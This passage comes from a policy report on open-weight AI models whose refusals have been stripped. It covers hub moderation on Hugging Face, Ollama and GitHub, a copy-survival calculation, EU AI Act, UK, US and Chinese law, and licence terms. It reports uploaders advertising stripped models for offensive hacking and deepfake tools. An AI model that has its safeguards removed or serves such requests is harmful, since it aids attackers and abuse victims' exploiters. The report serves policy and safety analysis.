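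| Account closure | Everything the account posted disappears | The owner can open another account |

Access conditions work best when the uploader wants to keep some people out, and the maker of a model stripped of its safeguards has little reason to do so. A hosting site could check identities itself, which would deter people who don't want their names attached to a download and leave a record for investigators. But the checks would also burden people who have ordinary reasons to use the model, and a single approved user can repost the file, as happened after Meta vetted applicants for LLaMA.

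Automatic scanning is meant to protect the person downloading a model. According to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, the security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before they download. A model can write malware on request without containing any, so it could pass the scan.

### What the rules prohibit

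Hugging Face's content policy allows immediate action against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

Neither clause mentions models with their safeguards removed. Someone may remove them for reasons unrelated to hacking, and many ordinary models can also write malicious code if a user phrases the request well. But according to ConductAtlas, another clause lets Hugging Face moderate content outside its listed categories, case by case, as machine learning develops.

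One part of the policy does consider how a model could be used. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Read literally, this could cover someone who removes a general model's refusals and posts the result without precautions. But elsewhere on the page, ConductAtlas describes this as a duty for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

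GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* rule bans projects that are designed for, or in any way encourage, using AI to make sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. GitHub looks at each project in context, including how its author has configured and marketed it.

Hacking tools come under separate, more permissive rules. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* ban content that directly supports an unlawful attack already causing technical harm, unless the content had a dual-use purpose before the abuse, meaning it could help defenders as well as attackers. According to *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub assumes that people publish dual-use content with good intentions and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse.

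Under these rules, GitHub might allow many of the 411 applications that 10a Labs classed as explicitly malicious if their authors presented them as security tools. ARTEX's developer, not GitHub, withdrew that program after attackers used it.

Ollama's registry includes the family of stripped models that 10a Labs found most often in applications, so Ollama evidently doesn't exclude a model just because its refusals have been removed. Ollama users may therefore still be able to download a model with one command after Hugging Face deletes it.

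### Judging a model by its possible uses

A moderator can tell whether a photograph breaks a rule by looking at it, but a model is harder to judge because it is both a file with particular contents and a tool whose output depends on what the user asks.

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* made consent central to the site's rules in 2023. Consent works as a test for an adapter that imitates a real person, but much less well for a hacking model, because the possible victims are unknown when someone uploads it.

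A model's name and description are the easiest evidence of its purpose. A rule based on these can catch uploaders who advertise a criminal use, but others can avoid it by changing the wording, as people did when they reposted models that Civitai had deleted.

A hub could test models instead of relying on their labels. Sending 50 harmful requests to each of 6,500 models would produce 325,000 answers, and software could judge most of them. The test would show whether a model complies, but not why somebody made it. Unaltered models also comply with some harmful requests, so the hub would have to decide how much compliance is too much.

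A ban on all stripped models would be easier to enforce than a ban on models designed for attacks, because moderators wouldn't have to infer the maker's intentions. But it would also affect people who study how refusals work, security researchers, and writers whose fiction sets off the safeguards. The International AI Safety Report takes a narrower position. According to WXXI News, it says hubs can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", but warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart.

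A complete ban would also lead many uploaders to stop labeling stripped models, since the label would lead to removal. Researchers and developers who rely on labels would then lose track of these models, and the hub might appear to have far fewer of them even though most were still there.

### What Hugging Face has removed and left up

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Many were still there, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an investigation for Transformer published on 11 November.

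He found one clear case of enforcement. In early October, Hugging Face took down a variant of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Z.AI had released GLM-5.3 in August, so the variant could have been available for about two months at most.

The account that posted the deleted model still had several others on the site, including one updated in the days before the article appeared. Among them was another stripped version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker doesn't report whether anyone had compared its weights with those of the deleted model. If the two were nearly identical, the removal would have done very little to limit access.

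The same account offered an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1, although Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro only 18 days before the article. Removing a model's refusals doesn't add skills that its developer left out of training, so this version may comply with more hacking requests without being any better at hacking.

Other accounts advertised models for attacks just as openly. One described its variant of GLM-5.3 as built for "offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what someone types. Hugging Face bans content that attempts to generate malicious code, and on an ordinary reading this model violates that ban at least as clearly as the one the company removed. The uploader could argue that the model is meant for penetration testing, which professionals also call "offensive cybersecurity".

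Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others. It may have acted on a complaint about a single repository, or it may have treated the remaining models as legitimate security tools. The company may also have taken down other models without anyone reporting the removals, so the total is unknown.

Hugging Face's written rules don't appear to have changed since Nvidia announced in September that it would buy the company. The content policy was still dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no changes to it as of 21 October 2026. Enforcement could become stricter or looser under the same wording, but a single removal in October is too little evidence of a change.

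Hugging Face's record on image tools also shows piecemeal enforcement. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported in June 2026 that the company had removed some deepfake tools after journalists found them the year before, but many others remained. Most of the accounts Transformer had identified in an earlier investigation still appeared to be open, although some or all of their content was gone. One user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of political figures. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content created without explicit consent, so there was little doubt that the rules covered these tools.

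Hugging Face has the most control over Spaces, a service that lets people try models on its site without downloading them. In June 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces by asking them to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven did, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited had any moderation of their output.

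AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Space, which recorded requests without producing pictures. It received 1,081 submissions in a week, and 73% were sexual. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a child or someone who appeared to be one. A single person could have sent many of these requests, so the figures don't show how many users were involved.

Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, told IBTimes UK (*Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*) that the platform had no safeguards and that most developers hadn't added their own. Hugging Face could screen requests to Spaces much as the operator of a hosted model does, so the difficulty of recalling downloaded files can't explain the lack of safeguards there.

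### The chance that a copy survives

10a Labs argues that deleting the original upload of a variant does little once others have copied it to different accounts and registries. A simple calculation shows how quickly complete removal gets harder as the number of copies grows.

Suppose a variant has n public copies, including the original, and each is removed independently with probability q. The chance of removing all of them is q multiplied by itself n times, or qⁿ. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

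1 − qⁿ

The average stripped model has 2.4 repackaged copies, so n is 3.4 counting the original. For the producer whose 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, n is about 10.4. Nobody has measured q, so the values in the table are only illustrative.

| Public copies | Survival if q = 50% | Survival if q = 80% | Survival if q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 3.4 | 91% | 53% | 16% |
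| 10.4 | 99.9% | 90% | 41% |

If hubs had an 80% chance of removing each copy, a variant with the average number of copies would still have a 53% chance of surviving, and a heavily copied variant would have a 90% chance. To cut the chance of survival to 10%, hubs would need a 97% chance of removing each copy in the average case and a 99% chance in the heavily copied one.

Assuming independence can overstate the chance of survival. Repackaged copies often keep the original's name, so a moderator who finds one can search for the rest. If hubs always found either every copy or none, the chance of survival at q = 80% would be 20%, however many copies there were.

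A hub can't easily find every copy automatically. It can record the hash of a deleted file and block exact duplicates, but repackaging changes the file and therefore the hash. Comparing weights would find many repackaged copies, but Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can confuse compression with fine-tuning, so a hub that relied on it might also delete harmless compressed copies of the original developer's model.

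Assuming independence can also make survival seem less likely than it is. If one copy sits on a hub that never removes stripped models, that copy's probability of removal, q, is zero and the variant is certain to survive. Sharing the file by BitTorrent has much the same effect. The calculation also treats removal as a single event, but someone can upload another copy the next day.

An average doesn't show how unevenly people copy models. Suppose eight out of ten stripped models have no repackaged copies and the other two have 12 each, which still averages 2.4. At q = 80%, each of the eight has a 20% chance of surviving and each of the two has a 94.5% chance, so about 35% of the models survive overall, not 53%. Removal would therefore get rid of more models than an estimate based on the average would predict, but the survivors would mostly be the most copied ones, which are probably the ones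 people want most.

The formula leaves out private copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counts 25 models that lacked proper safeguards and had more than a million downloads each. Some of those downloads are repeats, and at least one of the models is an unmodified base model. But if even one in a thousand downloads left a file that someone kept, each model would have at least a thousand private copies, and any owner could repost it.

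By removing a variant, a hub can reduce casual use even when it has almost no chance of eliminating every copy. A model that exists only on a few private drives is much less useful to a beginner than one at the top of a search page. Cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the resulting model to everyone.

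### Acting on the largest redistributors

Just three accounts posted 4,205 of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found, or 52%. A hub could cut the average number of copies per original from 2.4 to 1.1 by removing everything those accounts had repackaged. If it then removed each remaining copy with a probability of 80%, the average variant's chance of survival would fall from 53% to about 38%.

Closing the accounts would also remove a lot of ordinary material. The third-largest account offers more than 26,000 models, of which 364 are stripped copies, so closing it would remove about 70 other models for each stripped one. 10a Labs gives the stripped share as 6%, although these counts make it 1.4%, and under either figure nearly all of the account's models are not stripped copies.

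The case for closing the two larger accounts looks stronger, because 10a Labs estimates that stripped models make up 80% and 74% of their output. The third account's figures don't match, which is a reason to check the estimates for the other two before acting on them.

A hub could also regulate these accounts without closing them. It could delete only their stripped copies, or forbid them to repackage models it has already removed. It could require copies to keep the original's warning labels and access conditions, which would deal with the missing login checks that Sokhansanj noticed. Ordinary users would still have most of what they need. A large account with a public reputation also has more reason to cooperate than someone who uploads a single file and disappears.

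Others could take over the work, since it is easy to automate. The next largest redistributors after the top three are a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers and an automated service run by three people. Each has posted at most a few hundred stripped copies, but either could probably produce more if users asked.

Triangle104, the second-largest of the three accounts, provides a partial test because its profile and its 936 stripped copies have since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't report whether Hugging Face or the account's owner deleted them.

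If nobody replaced those files, the average number of repackaged copies fell only from about 2.4 to 2.1 per original. At q = 80%, that lowers the chance of survival from 53% to 50%. Losing them may have mattered more for models that no one else had repackaged. A follow-up count could show how many of the 936 copies reappeared elsewhere, which would be better evidence about replacement than either side has now.

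Even the official source of a model can't withdraw it by deleting it from a hosting site. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model with many variants. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy, and other users hosted replacements on the same site. The deletion mainly inconvenienced people who hadn't saved the file or didn't know where else to look.

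People can also recreate a deleted variant if the original model is still online. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found scripts for making such models on the hosting platforms themselves, and Weidmann's tool is another quick way to make them. Deleting a variant therefore does little to limit its spread unless the platform also removes the tool and the original model.

Hubs can probably do more to limit the spread of the largest models. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which would take 31 hours to download on the home connection assumed earlier. Few people can alter a file that size or afford to host it for strangers. Removing a stripped copy of such a model could keep it from many people who can rent powerful machines but lack the skill or patience to strip the original themselves. If the model is small enough to fit on a laptop, removing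 a stripped copy may delay these people by only a few minutes.

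## What does the law require of developers, modifiers and hosts?

Most new AI laws place duties on whoever trained a model. Someone who removes its safeguards usually uses too little computing power to come under the same rules, and a hosting site has few duties until somebody reports a problem. Laws against sexual images are stricter on modifiers because they depend on what a tool produces rather than how much computing power was used to train it.

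### The original developer

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model, normally its developer, must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

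These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Llama 3.3 and many of the other models whose safeguards people have removed.

Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative in the EU, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

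A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights to process each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the compute threshold. The developer would also have to test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if it planned to give the weights away.

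The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model, but the developer of an open model could take down only its own download page.

A developer outside the EU is also responsible for a model it makes available there. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from distribution and use, for example with a sentence in the licence, a company that still builds the model into a product for people in the EU becomes the provider and takes on the legal duty instead. The exclusion doesn't stop anyone in the EU from downloading the model.

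The United States has taken a lighter approach at the federal level. In 2024, NTIA advised against restricting existing open weights. The Trump administration went further and encouraged developers to release open weights. Its July 2025 plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, let developers choose between open and closed release.

California regulates the largest developers through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure their unreleased weights. The law still allows developers to publish weights.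 New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original as an indication of such a change.

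The table's example is a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its figures use the same estimate of six operations per weight per token.

| Work on the model | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of the original training | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| A typical small fine-tuning job | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The fine-tuning job is below the threshold by a factor of 500,000. To cross it, the modifier would have to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens, which very few people could afford.

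Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the developer used. If they can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This gives about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. The example job would still be about 70,000 times too small to reach the lower cutoff.

People who use abliteration, merging or repackaging are even further below the threshold, because these methods need little or no training. Almost all the producers and redistributors that 10a Labs counted would therefore fall below it, regardless of which requests their models would answer.

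The Commission chose a relative threshold so that the rule would treat small and large models alike. Training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing power, so a fixed threshold would catch modifiers of large models first. The Commission also wanted to spare the many people who adapt models for ordinary purposes. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

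Judging a modification by the computing power it used is sensible for most fine-tuning. A hospital that adapts a model to its own forms has changed little that a regulator needs to know about. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model changes when someone removes its safeguards. Doing this to Llama 2-Chat 13B took little training but greatly changed which requests it would carry out.

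A regulator could still argue that such a change makes someone a provider. The guidelines describe the one-third test as "indicative" and list systemic risk separately from capabilities. If a model could already help with a serious cyberattack but normally refused, removing its refusals might significantly change the risk without adding any capabilities. The Commission's FAQ makes this argument harder because it presents the one-third threshold as the test itself. Neither document binds the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

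The Act also defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free. A hobbyist who posts one model may not meet that definition. The service that 10a Labs found paying for a stripped version of a Mistral model looks much more commercial. The guidelines would normally treat a company that commissions a model and releases it under its own name as the provider, but this service could still rely on the one-third test.

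A modifier who becomes a provider might still be able to publish a model stripped of its refusals. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data, cover only the modification. The modifier wouldn't have to restore the refusals. Only the provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess and reduce that risk.

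This leaves the original developer with much of the responsibility for versions of its most capable models that have been stripped of safeguards. The European Commission justifies making large-scale modifiers responsible partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the systemic risk. By the same reasoning, a developer should foresee smaller, very common changes, including the removal of refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build a dangerous version of it, and tests like this would help a developer foresee the effects of such changes.

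California's law has a similar gap. It applies to a developer that itself uses, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. That threshold is about 200 million times the computation used for the fine-tuning job in the example. Someone who removes a frontier model's safeguards doesn't become a frontier developer just because the original model took a lot of computation to train.

A compute threshold low enough to cover people who strip safeguards by fine-tuning would also cover nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a model, and it would still miss people who strip them by editing weights directly. Lawmakers could instead regulate the effect of a modification, such as a large drop in refusals of dangerous requests. Regulators would then face the same difficulties as a hub that tests its models, and an uploader outside the country could ignore the rule.

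### Tools that make sexual images

The EU has adopted a rule based on an AI system's effect for one group of harms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The amendment also covers video and audio. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

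The bans on sexual deepfakes weren't part of the Commission's original proposal. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that both the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added them in their negotiating positions.

It is illegal to offer a system intended to make the banned material. It is also illegal to offer a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification" if the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The first rule applies however little computing power the provider used, so it covers somebody who sells a tool for undressing people in photographs even if the tool consists of a free base model and a small adapter.

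Adapters that only reproduce a person's face are harder to classify. A maker may say an adapter is for portraits, although others combine it with a sexually explicit model. Whether the adapter breaks the second rule depends partly on what counts as a significant technical modification. Loading a second adapter takes seconds and little skill, so there is a good argument that it doesn't count. Fine-tuning a model on new photographs is more likely to count.

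The same question affects developers of general image models. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. If people can delete the filter from a downloaded copy in a minute, a regulator may decide that it was never adequate. A developer that removed sexual images and pictures of children from the training data would have a better defence, since users would have to add the ability to generate them themselves.

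After someone gets around a safeguard, the provider must take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system. The law mentions open-source release as an example. The developer of an open model therefore probably has to fix only its official version and future releases.

The ban applies to AI *systems*, while people who publish an adapter or a weights file usually share only part of one. A website that turns visitors' photographs into fake nudes is clearly a system, but a bare file may not be one until somebody loads it into a program. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. Whether the final guidelines cover adapters will matter a great deal for sites like the old Civitai.

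Users break the ban if they use a system to make the forbidden material. But the AI Act calls users "deployers", and its definition of the term excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a deepfake at home for private reasons may therefore fall outside this ban, though the European Parliament and Council state that prosecutors can still use national criminal law against the same conduct.

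National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Somebody who builds an undressing tool on another company's open model would usually answer to a national authority. The Brussels Times reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and that victims can complain to the authorities or go to court. The authorities and courts may be unable to act against an anonymous uploader outside Europe.

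Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, addressed the tools more directly. It included an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. An adapter trained on photographs of an abuse victim fits that description closely. A general image model doesn't, even if an offender could misuse it, because nobody made or adapted it for that purpose.

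Including possession is important because most of this material circulates in closed forums and on private computers. Police would still have to find and seize a computer, but they could then bring a charge over the adapter without proving that its owner had shared it or made a particular image with it.

The same bill extended an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to guidance on using AI to make abuse images. Few other rules target instructions for misusing a model, and this one does not cover most jailbreak prompts or guides to altering models. A broader ban would be hard to write without also applying to researchers and journalists who describe how safeguards fail.

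### Hosting sites

A model hub doesn't become the provider of a model just because it stores the file. In the European Commission's example, a developer who uploads a model to another company's repository remains the model's provider. Uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the European market if the upload is part of a commercial activity.

Hubs have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. A hosting service generally isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it learns of the content and doesn't act quickly. It also has to give people a way to report such content. Since 2 December, a report that a repository offers a banned undressing tool may therefore put legal pressure on a hub to remove it. There is no comparable ban on language models whose refusals have been removed.

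On the first day of the bans, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of undressing apps and stopping users, including children, from downloading illegal ones. The recipients listed by The Brussels Times include no model hub. Starting with app stores makes sense if the aim is to protect most people quickly, because people without technical skills find finished tools there, but it leaves the supply of models behind those tools largely untouched.

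In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026, sites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against sites that don't comply.

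The law covers published images, and an adapter is a set of numbers that contains no viewable picture. Someone depicted in a sexual image in the gallery of a site like Civitai could demand that the site remove the image, but might not be able to use the same procedure to have the adapter that produced it removed. Anyone who still had the adapter could then generate a different image, which the duty to remove identical copies wouldn't cover.

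A 48-hour deadline is reasonable for images, because a moderator can check the picture a victim reports. If hosts had a similar deadline to judge whether someone made a language model for criminal hacking, many would delete anything that drew a complaint, including security researchers' work.

### China's proposed export controls

China's rules matter because Chinese companies now release many of the models that people modify. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading", according to Ding and Anderson.

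The restriction's effect on open weights depends on what counts as an export. A Chinese company that posts a model on a public site makes it available in every country. Officials could treat that as an export and use the restriction to stop the release of the most capable weights. They could also apply it only to hosted services abroad or to sales to particular customers, which might leave free downloads unrestricted. Restricting paid access but not free weights would be strange, since the company would lose control of only the free copy.

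The wording on attack tools is unclear too. If "capable of attacking" includes any model that can find and exploit a serious flaw, the ban could cover general programming models. If it means products built for attacks, the ban might cover a program like ARTEX but not the DeepSeek models that did much of the work.

Two months before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hadn't yet decided how to balance openness and control. Webster points out that when China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more open source in a July speech, he went on to call for security and controllability. Some observers had taken the call for open source as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster also notes that officials could have stopped the release of models such as Kimi K3 and evidently didn't consider the risk unacceptable.

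Webster says openness benefits China by attracting foreign users who build on Chinese technology, drawing attention that helps startups raise money, and creating competition for expensive American services. He doubts that fear of political dissent will end the policy, because the government already monitors online communication and the best models need costly hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason for ending it.

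Other researchers also expected tighter rules as the models improved. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that some models were too dangerous to release, especially openly. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber skills as strategic assets. A government with that view might instead keep the best models for its own use, which would limit foreign copies without making the models safer.

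Even a strict version of the ban would mostly affect future releases, because people outside China already have the existing models. The share of new variants based on Chinese models might fall over several years as the existing ones became outdated, provided other developers didn't release equally good replacements.

### What licences can add

A developer can forbid things that the law allows, but only if its licence includes such terms. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the permissive licences that modifiers most often switch to, require little more than keeping the legal notices. Apache also requires people to mark the files they changed. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model under either licence but meets these conditions hasn't broken the licence, so the developer can't enforce it against them.

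Other licences say more about use and redistribution:

| Licence | What someone who shares a variant must do | What it says about harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Nothing |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | Nothing |
| Llama 3.2 Community License | Include the licence and start the variant's name with "Llama" | Users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy |
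| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, used for early versions of Stable Diffusion | Pass on the same restrictions on use | Bans a list of uses, including harming or exploiting children |

Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 comes closest to a direct ban on stripped models, because it forbids people to deliberately circumvent or remove safety measures. Anyone who strips the model therefore breaks the terms, even if nobody uses the result for anything harmful.

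Licence restrictions can affect a developer's own legal duties. The European Commission won't treat a licence as open-source if it limits a model to research or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Llama's licence requires such permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Meta couldn't use it to claim the open-source exemption. But the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, so a developer can forbid those uses and keep the exemption.

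The developer normally has the right to enforce these terms. Someone harmed by a variant isn't a party to the licence, so they would usually have to rely on other law. A hosting site can remove a model that breaks its parent's licence, but it might not check the licence unless somebody complains.

A developer that wants to sue has to identify the uploader, who may be anonymous and in another country. A copyright claim is uncertain because software sets the weights during training, and courts may not regard them as the work of a human author. A claim for breach of contract avoids that question, but the developer has to show that the uploader accepted the terms, which is harder if the uploader got the file from a third party under an MIT label. A modifier can't give away rights that the original developer withheld, but the next user may honestly believe that the label is correct.

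The best-known attempt at enforcement concerned the leaked LLaMA weights. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a project that helped people download them, and GitHub disabled the project. Meta didn't have to prove in court that copyright protects weights, since sites often remove material when they receive a formal notice. The notice made the files a little harder to find but didn't affect the copies people were sharing by BitTorrent.

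No court appears to have ruled against someone for publishing a safety-stripped model in breach of its licence. Developers have little reason to sue, because a lawsuit would cost far more than the alteration did, a hobbyist probably couldn't pay damages, and the case might frighten off the legitimate users the developer hoped to attract by opening the model. A takedown notice to a large hub is cheaper and doesn't require the developer to find the uploader. Meta could try this against the stripped versions of Llama 3.2 that still carry the name its licence requires, although uploaders could then drop the name.
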